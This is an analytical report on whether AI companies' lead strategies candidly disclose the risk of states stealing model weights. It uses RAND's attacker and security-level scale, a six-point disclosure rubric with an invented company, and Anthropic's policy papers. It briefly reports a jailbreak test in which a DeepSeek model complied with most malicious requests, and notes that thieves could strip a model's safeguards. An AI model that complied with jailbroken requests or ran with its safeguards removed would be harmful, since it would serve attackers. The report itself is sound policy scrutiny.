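# How candidly AI lead strategies describe the risk that states will steal the models

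## AI leads, stolen weights and the scale used to rate security

A lead strategy is a published plan in which a good outcome depends on some countries or developers staying ahead of others in artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies, independent researchers and the US government have all written such plans. Some authors want democracies to hold the strongest systems before authoritarian states do. Others want whoever leads to be some months ahead, with enough time to slow down and make their systems safe before a rival catches up. Both kinds of plan need the lead to last, but much of a lead in AI is stored in a file that a rival could copy.

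AI leads can be short. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks strategies for keeping advanced AI from acting against its developers' intentions by how much political will each would take. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead for this work, about two to nine months. A rival that stole the company's best model could erase much of that lead. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says such a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage".

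Companies that write lead strategies also publish security policies, and some of those policies do not commit to stopping the hacking services of major states. Whether a lead strategy discloses this limit is a question of candour and is separate from how good the security is, since a company with modest defences can still describe them frankly.

### What a thief gets and still lacks

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard reference on the subject, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model without stealing it needs the chips, training data and technical improvements that went into it. According to RAND, the American nonprofit research organisation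 that published the report, a rival who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, or structural plan. Running the model cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) at 2024 estimates, and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

Someone who steals a jet engine still has to learn how to build another, but someone who steals a model's weights can copy them again at almost no cost, and every copy works exactly as well as the original. The developer still has its own file, so it may not notice the theft, and it can't get the copy back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that nobody can recall every copy of weights that have become public, whereas a company that hosts its own model can send a fix to all users at once. A thief could ignore the fixes and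 also remove the safeguards.

Nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. This offers limited reassurance, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

A thief who steals a model may still lack what it takes to build a comparable AI industry, most obviously the chips to run millions of copies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares running copies of a model to "virtual employees" and puts US computing capacity at roughly ten times China's, so the same model would give China about a tenth of the workforce. More recently, the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reported that leading Chinese AI founders put their country roughly two years behind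 because of its shortage of computing power.

Ord (2025) takes the point about chips further in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. If each task needs a hundred times as much computation, a given stock of chips can handle only one per cent as many tasks. A thief who wanted to use the model on the same scale as its developer would then pay far more to run it than the developer paid to train it. This holds best in Ord's scenario, where training runs stop growing, because larger training runs would raise the cost that the thief avoids.

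A thief also lacks the developer's staff. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he calls hastily written, Banerjee argues that the weights reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer does its research. They also don't come with the infrastructure for serving the model to the public at a competitive price. But he adds that an attacker good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the research secrets too.

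Suppose a developer is six months ahead and a rival copies its newest model on 1 January. The rival then has an equally good model, though perhaps not equal chips. If the developer finishes a better model in June, the gap opens again, unless the rival steals that one too or has used the first to speed up its own research. Banerjee thinks a stolen model could have decent value for speeding up research. A model that the developer has kept for internal use, and that makes its research five times faster, might do the same for the thief, and a country that was behind could then overtake. How far a single theft sets the leader back therefore depends heavily on which model is stolen, since an old one that resembles what anyone can download is worth little.

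In a separate post, *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, Greenblatt expects rivals to steal key early models if very capable AI comes soon. The gap between the two sides would then depend mostly on computing power, and also on how long each takes to adapt to the model and how well each uses it. On that view, the leader's remaining advantage after a theft would be mainly in chips, which may not be the advantage a given plan was based on.

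### Losing a lead without losing the weights

A rival can also catch up without stealing the weights. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, which copies some of that model's ability. Ordinary customer access may be enough to do this. In February 2026, three leading US developers disclosed what Just Security describes as industrial-scale extraction from their models.

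Research ideas spread too, mostly through people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion study on this problem, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a rival who learned a year's worth of a leader's methods could do about as much as if it had tripled its chips. Such methods live in code, documents and researchers' heads, and some are simple enough to pass on in a conversation at a party. The study's example is training a model on human ratings of its answers. A rival who learned of this technique before its publication would have had no new model to run, but with the necessary chips, data and engineers it could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

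In practice these losses overlap, and RAND (2024) counts distillation among the ways to attack a model's weights. But a company may reasonably protect its weights and its ideas to different standards, so readers can infer little about one from a promise about the other. Readers can most easily compare a lead strategy with a security policy when the threat is theft of weights, because weights are specific objects stored in a known location and a company can say which attackers it expects to keep out.

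### Five kinds of attacker, five security levels

The usual terms for describing how secure model weights are come from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct methods that could help someone reach the weights. It sorted attacks into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time, money and prior access behind them, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions in 2026, and the table condenses them.

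| Security level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
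| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources behind them | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

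The line between SL3 and SL4 matters most for lead strategies because it separates well-resourced criminals and some insiders from states. An OC4 operation has ten times the staff and budget of an OC3 operation and, more importantly, the backing of a government, which gives it legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND found eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for everyone up to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. A developer could fully implement SL3 without addressing any of those eight, because SL3 does not require it.

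Insiders can fall under either OC3 or OC4. An angry employee acting alone belongs to OC3, but one whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted can draw on that service's money and training, and looks much more like part of an OC4 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address planted operatives at the fourth level of their parallel scale for research ideas, and warn that detecting them remains difficult even at that level. A company that says it protects its weights against "insiders" may therefore mean fewer kinds of insider than a reader would assume.

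The line between SL4 and SL5 is easier to overlook because states can be the attackers at both levels. The scale rates operations rather than countries, so the same agency might run a routine OC4 operation against one firm and an OC5 operation against another, depending on how badly its government wants what the firm has. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but few OC5 operations. A government that believed advanced AI would settle the balance of power would have good reason to use one of those few on a leading developer. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft specification for the top level, starts from a similar premise. Its main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and it says states have strong incentives to acquire such capabilities or to keep rivals from getting them.

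No level guarantees that a model won't be stolen. RAND says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, and more cautiously describes SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority ones. A system that thwarts most attacks can still fail if an attacker keeps trying. If a developer stops 95 per cent of attempts, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is about 64 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since real attempts are not independent and a developer learns from those it catches, but they show why a level that seems adequate against one attack may not protect a lead for years.

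### The goal of a level and its list of measures

Each security level has a goal (the attacker it should stop) and a benchmark (a list of concrete measures). RAND placed each measure at the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the attack method that the measure guards against, then revised the lists in several rounds with its experts. Each level keeps the measures from the levels below it and adds many more. SL3 includes two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. At SL5, weights that are not in production use are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world.

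The benchmark is an estimate of the minimum needed to meet the goal. RAND says it is neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and a developer might reach the same goal with somewhat different measures. A developer might also adopt nearly every measure and still miss the goal, because strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another. One forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine would be enough of a gap. A company that says "We meet SL3" could therefore mean that it expects to stop OC3 attackers or that it has adopted the measures on the SL3 list, and the two claims need different evidence.

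The link between the listed measures and the security goal is also weaker at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details at SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also did not say which level a company should reach. That depends on what the model can do and who would want it, and a lead strategy is one place where a company gives its own view of both.

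### Whether anyone can reach SL5

RAND (2024) states, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It adds that carrying out all the SL5 measures will probably take help from the national security community. The wording is narrower elsewhere in the report. The summary says that protecting models that interact with the internet against the most capable attackers is "currently not feasible", and that the measures needed may take a long time, for example five years, to develop and deploy. The chapter on security levels says that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice cannot defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Many of the SL5 measures therefore do not exist yet, though RAND left out any that would need novel research.

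A company would need a government's help because the SL5 list includes protection equivalent to what the United States requires for top secret intelligence. Bengio and colleagues note that AI developers cannot see the classified threat intelligence that governments hold, and that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

People have since begun to design for SL5, the top level. Besides the draft standard, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, and accepts limited connectivity and fixed software as trade-offs. These plans do not show that any developer has reached SL5, but they make it look more like a very expensive engineering project than an impossibility. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that nobody publicly states which level a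 given laboratory has reached, so outsiders have to estimate it.

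## Six checks for judging how candid a plan is

To judge how candid a company is about theft, a reader needs two documents. The strategy paper argues for a lead, and may be an essay by the chief executive or a policy submission to a government. The safety framework is the company's policy for matching protections to dangerous capabilities, and it usually contains most of what the company has published about securing its model weights. The reader asks six questions about the two documents together and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2.

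| Check | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead claimed | Expresses only a wish to stay ahead | Names the rival or the length of the lead | Names both |
| 2. Attackers in scope | Names no attacker | Names some attackers but leaves states to inference | Says plainly which state operations, if any, the company tries to stop |
| 3. Present level stated | Gives only a goal, or nothing | Claims to meet a standard, without a date or a clear link to attackers | Gives a dated level that readers can tie to attackers |
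| 4. Commitment or recommendation | Leaves unclear whether the company has bound itself to stop states | Recommends such protection, or commits to it without a date or on a condition that others control | Commits by a date or before a stated capability, or says outright that it makes no commitment |
| 5. Gap stated in the strategy itself | Doesn't mention theft | Mentions theft or security, but not the company's own limits | States which attackers the company can't stop |
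| 6. Consequence for the lead | Draws none | Says a theft would hurt the lead | Says roughly how much of the lead would remain, or how the plan would change |

A company earns points only for openness. One that writes "We do not try to stop foreign intelligence services" gets full marks on the check for which attackers are in scope. Reporting the six scores separately is better than adding them up, because a company could total 8 with full marks on the first four checks even if its strategy paper never mentions theft.

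### Where to look and what misleads

A strategy paper normally names the rival in its main text, but any figure for the length of the lead may be in a footnote or an appendix scenario. It helps to note whether the lead is in models, which a thief could copy, or in chips. "Democracies must stay ahead" scores 0 because it gives neither a rival nor a margin.

Readers can check which attackers a plan covers by looking for a list under the security standard in the safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes this much quicker. It quotes twelve companies' frameworks, eleven of which cover the security of model weights, and the wording varies widely. xAI describes its standards as sufficient to keep "a motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information, leaving readers to infer that the same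 assurance doesn't extend to states. Microsoft undertakes to protect high-risk models against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". NVIDIA promises "rigorous security protocols" without specifying any attackers.

Anthropic's entry shows why the list matters more than the headline. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company set itself the standard of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. Readers need the list that follows to learn that "most attackers" includes some state programmes but not others.

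"State-of-the-art" misleads in a different way, because it compares a company's defences with those of other companies. If nobody in the industry can stop a capable state, state-of-the-art security can't either. "Industry best practices", which OpenAI uses in describing its approach, has the same weakness.

Frameworks mostly describe what a company will do once a model reaches some capability, so the company's current security level is more likely to appear in a system card, the safety document published with a new model. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to estimate each company's level. Its author accepts Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented SL2. OpenAI had declared that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks but didn't say which attackers it could stop, so the author guessed that its level was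 slightly above SL2.

Readers can easily mistake a goal for an achievement. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, defines four security levels, three of which mention attackers with state backing. The third calls for security that can resist "even concerted attempts, with support from state programs", and the fourth is nearly identical. The definitions show that G42 has considered state attackers, but they don't explain what the top level adds or which level the company has reached.

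Whether a company has committed itself to stopping states depends on the verbs and conditions in its plan, which are often in a table or a footnote. A company that writes "we recommend" instead of "we will" has not made a commitment. In the versions that METR quotes, Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate its AI research, but adds that "the frontier AI field as a whole" must take this on. Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Magic, a developer of coding models, plans controls that will make theft extremely difficult for non-state actors "and eventually state-level actors", which sets no date for stopping states.

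A promise to protect models only if competitors do the same is especially weak in a lead strategy. If the strategy works, the leader will be the first to hold a model worth a state's best efforts to steal, before competitors have had much reason to adopt the same protection. The promise would then not bind the company just when it needed the security. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let the company judge its safeguards against those of its competitors.

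Commitments also change, and a changelog is the quickest way to find out when. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between September 2023 and February 2026. A reader can use the dates to check whether the company rewrote a requirement shortly before it took effect. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, Anthropic did this at least once, when it added an exclusion to its security standard just before it had to meet that standard.

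Quoting an old version of a policy can make a company's commitments look stronger than they are. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the earlier policy specified the protections required at each capability level and included a commitment to pause. The current version is weaker on pausing, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has urged Anthropic to reverse the change.

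Only the strategy paper counts for the last two checks. A reader can search it, footnotes included, for "theft", "weights", "espionage" and "security". A link to the safety framework isn't enough, since a minister who reads the strategy may never open the framework. A request for government help with security implies a weakness without stating it, and usually scores 1. For the check on the consequence for the lead, a sentence calling theft "a serious national security risk" is true but doesn't explain what would happen to the lead. A full answer might be that the company would lose its advantage in models until its next release, but keep its advantage in chips.

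### An invented plan, scored

Suppose a company called Tarn Labs publishes a strategy paper containing this passage:

> The United States is 12 to 18 months ahead of China in AI. We should use that time to make advanced systems safe. No company on its own can protect its models from a determined state, so the government should help.

Its safety framework has a section on security:

> Our standard covers criminals, terrorists and insiders, but not foreign intelligence services. Our target is SL3. We will reach SL4 before any model can automate our research, provided other leading developers do the same.

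Tarn gets 2 for the lead because it names the rival and the margin. It also gets 2 for the attackers in scope because it says outright that it doesn't try to stop foreign intelligence services. It gets 0 for the present security level, since a company could write "Our target is SL3" whether it was nearly there or had barely started. The SL4 promise gets 1 because it has a trigger but depends on other developers. Tarn gets another 0 because the strategy paper doesn't say how a theft would affect the 12-to-18-month lead.

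Two careful readers could disagree about whether the strategy paper itself states the gap. One would give it a 2, because if no company can stop a determined state on its own, Tarn clearly can't. The other would give it a 1, because the sentence is about the industry. Someone who read only the strategy might think Tarn stops everything short of a state's best effort, when it has put even routine state operations out of scope.

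The lower score seems slightly better, because the missing information bears directly on how long the lead would last. But the higher score is also reasonable, and anyone who publishes such scores should print the sentence next to the number. Tarn's total is 6 or 7 out of 12.

### Weak and frank, strong and silent

Tarn's score doesn't measure how hard its models are to steal. Tarn may have quietly built defences that would stop most routine state operations, and its score would be the same. A competitor with weaker defences could be more candid than Tarn. It could get full marks for both the attackers in scope and the present level by writing a dated statement that it can stop a lone hacker but not a criminal gang or a state. A company could also score well by lying, so the checks need to be combined with outside evidence.

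Companies may fairly withhold details that would help an attacker choose a method, such as where they keep copies of the weights or which faults they have yet to fix. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index of what AI developers disclose, says Anthropic declined to publish an organisation chart partly because it could be a security risk for employees who work on sensitive aspects of the model. That seems reasonable. Anthropic also withheld the model's cost and architecture to protect its competitive position. That reason hardly applies to the six checks, because a competitor gains little from learning which attackers a company plans for.

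A capable intelligence service also gains little from reading that a company's plan isn't meant to stop it, since it can learn more by probing the company's systems. So security gives companies little reason to hide which attackers a plan covers, the status of a commitment or the likely effect of a theft on their lead. Disclosing the current level of security is riskier, because a less capable state could use a precise statement to estimate how much effort a theft would take. A company could publish only the broad class of attackers it can stop ("criminal groups but not states") and show the detailed test results to an auditor.

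### What existing ratings cover

Outside organisations already rate or compare what companies disclose about safety. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with grades from a panel of seven experts. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The grades contain almost no information about the theft of weights. The institute says it can't assess what companies invest in protecting weights because they rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their own models. It also acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice.

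The index is more useful for judging whether companies keep their commitments. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds, some citing competitors' actions. One of the index's 37 indicators covers each company's strategy for existential safety, meaning its plans for controlling and governing extremely capable AI, but none covers whether that strategy relies on a lead over a rival state.

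SaferAI's assessment deals more directly with theft. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for the software company Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. One criterion is whether a company matches its capability thresholds with a stated level of security. G42 scored 90 per cent on it (the paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework), Google DeepMind and Meta 75 per cent, and OpenAI 10 per cent. Meta's score rests at least partly on a promise to limit access to "a small number of experts", which does not specify an attacker.

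SaferAI's scores for the security measures themselves differ even more from the results of the six checks. Amazon scored highest, at 74 per cent, with nearly three pages of detail that even covered its encryption standards, and xAI scored 0. Yet in the passages that METR quotes, xAI names a class of attacker and Amazon doesn't, so xAI would do better on the check for which attackers are in scope. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Stelling and colleagues assess whether a framework describes the required processes, not whether those processes are good, and they accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about a given passage.

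METR prints the companies' wording side by side without scoring it. For the six checks, this is often more helpful than a grade because so much depends on a verb or a qualifying clause. However, METR's latest edition dates from December 2025 and, like Stelling and colleagues, uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

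New law should keep supplying material for these comparisons. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased model weights, although the clause refers to their "cybersecurity practices" and does not mention naming the attackers those practices should stop. Readers also need to compare each company's framework with its strategy paper. Stelling and colleagues and METR compare frameworks with one another, and the Future of Life Institute grades a much wider range of conduct, but none of them compares a company's strategy paper with its security standard. A company could therefore do well on all of their measures while claiming a two-year lead that one theft might end.

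## Anthropic's case for a democratic lead

Anthropic has argued since 2024 that democracies should be the first to build very capable AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the plan an "entente" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in AI, even if only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. Amodei does not list protecting the finished models from theft among these means. The coalition would use its advantage for military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. One critic, Tegmark, calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" in *The AGI Entente Delusion*.

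His later essays focus mostly on chips. Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the American frontier. The essay describes two possible worlds for 2026 and 2027. If China gets millions of advanced chips, both it and the US will have AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. If it doesn't, "only the US and its allies have these models", and they may be able to make a temporary lead last, because AI can help to build better AI. Amodei thinks well-enforced export controls are the most important factor in which of these happens. He argues that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but not a hundred billion dollars' worth. That is a good argument about chips, which are bulky and expensive. It doesn't apply to model weights, which are a file, and the essay doesn't mention their theft.

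In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei said a lead would give the United States time to make its own AI systems safe. If it were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months on safety and still be in front. He also said he didn't want a very powerful model to reach China "by being stolen".

His example shows why theft matters so much to a plan like this. A country that spends six months of a two-year lead on safety is still 18 months ahead. But if a rival copied its best model just before the pause, the rival would have an equally good model and six months to improve it. The leader might not notice the theft, and could slow down believing it still had a two-year lead.

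Amodei returned to the same idea in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argues that denying chips to autocracies would slow them for a few years, giving democracies a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully. A footnote adds that the delay wouldn't last longer because autocracies will eventually make their own chips. The essay comes close to discussing theft twice. Amodei warns that powerful AI could probably break into any computer system in the world, which would presumably include an AI company's. He also worries that governments could seize large data centres on their territory and use the models running inside. But he doesn't connect either danger to the buffer, and the essay doesn't mention security at AI companies or the possibility of a state copying a model's weights.

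### The 2028 paper

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, starts from the claim that whichever political systems produce the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limited how far they could go, and AI may remove that limit. AI will also affect the military balance. A government that controls a model with a new ability, such as finding software flaws, could deploy it "in weeks, not years". Anthropic names the Chinese Communist Party as the rival because China is the only other country with well-funded, highly talented companies near the frontier.

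Anthropic also makes a safety argument for a wide lead. In a close race, companies on both sides would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic says Chinese developers already do less on safety. Only three of the 13 top Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In US government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go better if the United States were well ahead.

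The paper says the current American lead in model capability is "at least several months", though it calls such estimates uncertain. It says governments that act now may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. In the more hopeful of its two scenarios, American companies release much more capable models in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster. The main text doesn't show how Anthropic arrived at 12 to 24 months, so the range is better read as a goal than a forecast.

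The case for believing in such a lead rests on computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if it tightens its restrictions. Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips grows into a durable lead in AI, because more computing power lets companies run more experiments, which lead to better training methods, and AI models increasingly do some of that research themselves.

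If chips matter this much, China should be much further behind than it is. Anthropic gives two reasons why it isn't. The first is that China gets access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is possible because American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use.

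The other channel is access to American models, mostly through distillation, which Chinese developers carry out using thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says this produces "near-frontier capability at a fraction of the cost" and calls it "systematic industrial espionage". It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese companies use distillation to avoid building their own supply of training data. Chinese companies also use American models as research tools to speed up their work.

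Anthropic then asks governments for three things:

- **Chips:** close the loopholes on smuggling, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment, and spend more on enforcement.
- **Models:** punish and deter distillation, perhaps with a law stating clearly that it is illegal, and make it easier for American companies to share information about attacks with one another and with the government.
- **Exports:** promote American AI abroad, so that other countries don't come to depend on Chinese systems.

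### What the paper leaves out

The main text of the 2028 paper doesn't mention the theft of model weights and makes no request about security at AI companies. It uses "espionage" only for distillation. The closest it comes is a line in the hopeful scenario, where better AI helps defenders make "national security assets, IP, and communications networks more secure". "IP" (intellectual property) could include model weights. But the line presents better security as a benefit of the lead, though the lead also depends on it.

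Anthropic considers China capable of such a theft. It writes in the same paper that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to hack governments and corporations across the world. In the worse scenario, Chinese military hackers break into additional critical infrastructure in most countries. Anthropic does not name AI companies among the targets.

The paper's main figure, 12 to 24 months, is how long China would have to wait for a comparable model. If Chinese hackers stole a 2028 model in the month of its release, that wait would end as soon as they had it running. A shortage of chips would still limit how many copies they could run. But the paper says that a government can put a new military capability to use within weeks, and it lists continued access to American models for research among the reasons China catches up in the worse scenario. Anthropic also has no way to cut off a stolen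 copy comparable to closing a fraudulent account when it finds one.

The emphasis on distillation has reasonable explanations. American companies have seen it happen on a large scale, while nobody had publicly documented a confirmed theft of weights by the end of 2025. A company might also regard protecting its weights as its own job, and a paper addressed to governments as the wrong place to discuss it. The second explanation is weaker, because Anthropic asks for help with distillation, which is also an attack on a company's own systems, and had asked for help with theft a year earlier.

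### Where Anthropic does discuss theft

In its March 2025 submission to the White House on the AI Action Plan, a national strategy, Anthropic (2025) called for export controls that would "widen the U.S. AI lead". Frontier models are made with computing power that the United States has denied to some countries, which makes them even more attractive to steal. Anthropic warned that the theft of just one "could significantly harm the entire export control regime", because the thief would immediately have what the restricted chips had produced.

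This is the link that the 2028 paper lacks, and it came under the heading "Dramatically improve the security of U.S. frontier labs". Anthropic made eight requests there:

- classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could share information about threats
- joint work with intelligence agencies, including those of close allies, to monitor what adversaries can do
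- a higher priority for intelligence on adversaries' AI development
- faster security clearances for people in the industry
- new federal standards for the digital and physical security of the computing clusters that train and run models
- technical standards for keeping weights encrypted even while a model is running
- incentives for better security, through the government's rules for buying AI
- a study of the security that highly autonomous models might need

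None of these would require a company to reach a particular level of protection, but most would give companies information, standards or a commercial reason to do more. Elsewhere in the submission, Anthropic recommended export restrictions on some model weights, which would stop companies from selling or sending them abroad but do little to prevent theft. It also warned that companies seeking cheap energy could expose weights to theft by storing them in authoritarian countries. It urged the government to get AI companies to share more about "the security practices they use to prevent them being stolen", but did not describe its own.

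Model theft was almost absent from Anthropic's case by July 2025, when the White House published the finished plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for chip controls and transparency rules. It repeated the concern that companies might move abroad for energy and expose "sensitive technology to foreign adversaries", but didn't renew any of the requests on theft. Anthropic's *Policy*, its standing statement of positions, also supports a democratic lead through chip controls and protection from distillation, but doesn't mention stolen weights.

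Anthropic returned to the risk of theft in June 2026, a month after the 2028 paper, in a proposal for regulating the largest AI developers. *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) says that weights are valuable targets for attackers, "including for sophisticated state actors", and that a model is "not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied". The proposed law would require developers to run a security programme that protects weights, training systems and internal research against outsiders and insiders. They would have to regularly simulate attacks to test their defences, and tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. They would also have to report any theft of a model's weights to the agency within 15 days of discovering it.

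These requests are much firmer than those of 2025, but they leave open whether developers must defend against states, the question that matters most for a lead. The explanation mentions state attackers, but the proposed rule refers only to "external and insider threats" and to protection "scaled to the consequences of compromise". A developer could argue that a programme built to stop criminals meets that description. Developers would describe their security to the public only "at a general level", so the law might not make any of them say whether they try to stop states, though the agency would get detailed documents on request. Anthropic lists civil penalties for failing to run evaluations, publish a safety framework or report incidents, but lists none for weak security.

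The framework is about preventing catastrophes and contains no argument that anyone should lead. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside it, covers both subjects separately. In the section on regulation, he asks for "strong security standards that protect their model weights" and for companies to work with the government against major attackers. Four sections later, he argues that democracies should form a coalition, share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He doesn't mention theft there. He says the coalition should adopt the policies from the earlier sections internationally, so a reader could infer that protecting weights is part of the plan, but he never says that the coalition's lead depends on it.

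### Scores for the lead, the gap and the consequence

The table applies three of the six checks to the main texts published since March 2025. The 2028 paper's scores are for its main text.

| Text | Lead claimed | Gap stated in the strategy itself | Consequence for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House submission, March 2025 | 1: names China, gives no length | 1: asks for much better security across the industry | 1: one theft could harm the whole system of export controls |
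| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | 2: names China and a buffer of "a few years" | 0 | 0 |
| *2028*, May 2026 | 2: names China and 12 to 24 months | 0 | 0 |
| *Advanced AI Framework*, June 2026 | 0: claims no lead | 1: names state actors as a threat to weights | 0 |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | 1: names China, gives no length | 1: asks for standards to protect weights | 0 |

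The only two texts that give a length for the lead are also the only two that don't mention the theft of weights. For stating the gap, a score below 1 seems right for the 2028 paper, because a company that blocked every fraudulent account would still have to protect its weights, and a reader of the paper would not learn this. Someone could fairly give it a 1, on the grounds that distillation is a kind of theft and Anthropic admits that companies need help to stop it.

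No text scores a 2 for stating the gap, because none names the attackers that Anthropic itself can't stop. The White House submission comes closest, but it describes a weakness of "U.S. frontier labs" in general. Anthropic could have been more candid by citing its own safety framework, whose ASL-3 Security Standard leaves some state attackers out of scope.

The submission gets a 1 on the consequence for the lead because it explains how a theft would do damage but not how much. To get a 2, it would have needed something like an estimate of how long China could match the best American model before the next one came out and how many copies China could run in the meantime.

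## Which attackers Anthropic's security standard leaves out

Anthropic's lead strategy doesn't say which thieves the company can stop, but its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is much more informative. The policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model that passes a set capability threshold needs the protections of a higher level. The ASL-3 Security Standard is the part of the third level that deals with theft of model weights. It differs from RAND's SL3 because Anthropic drew up its own list of attackers.

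Anthropic issued four versions of the policy between September 2023 and May 2025. Over that time it promised less against both states and insiders.

| Version | States | Insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Cannot steal the weights "without significant expense" | Promises a stronger insider-threat programme and excludes nobody |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Covers untargeted state campaigns, but not programmes that "specifically target us" | Covers employees, except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" |
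| 2.1, March 2025 | Keeps the same list, and says which future models would need protection from states | No change |
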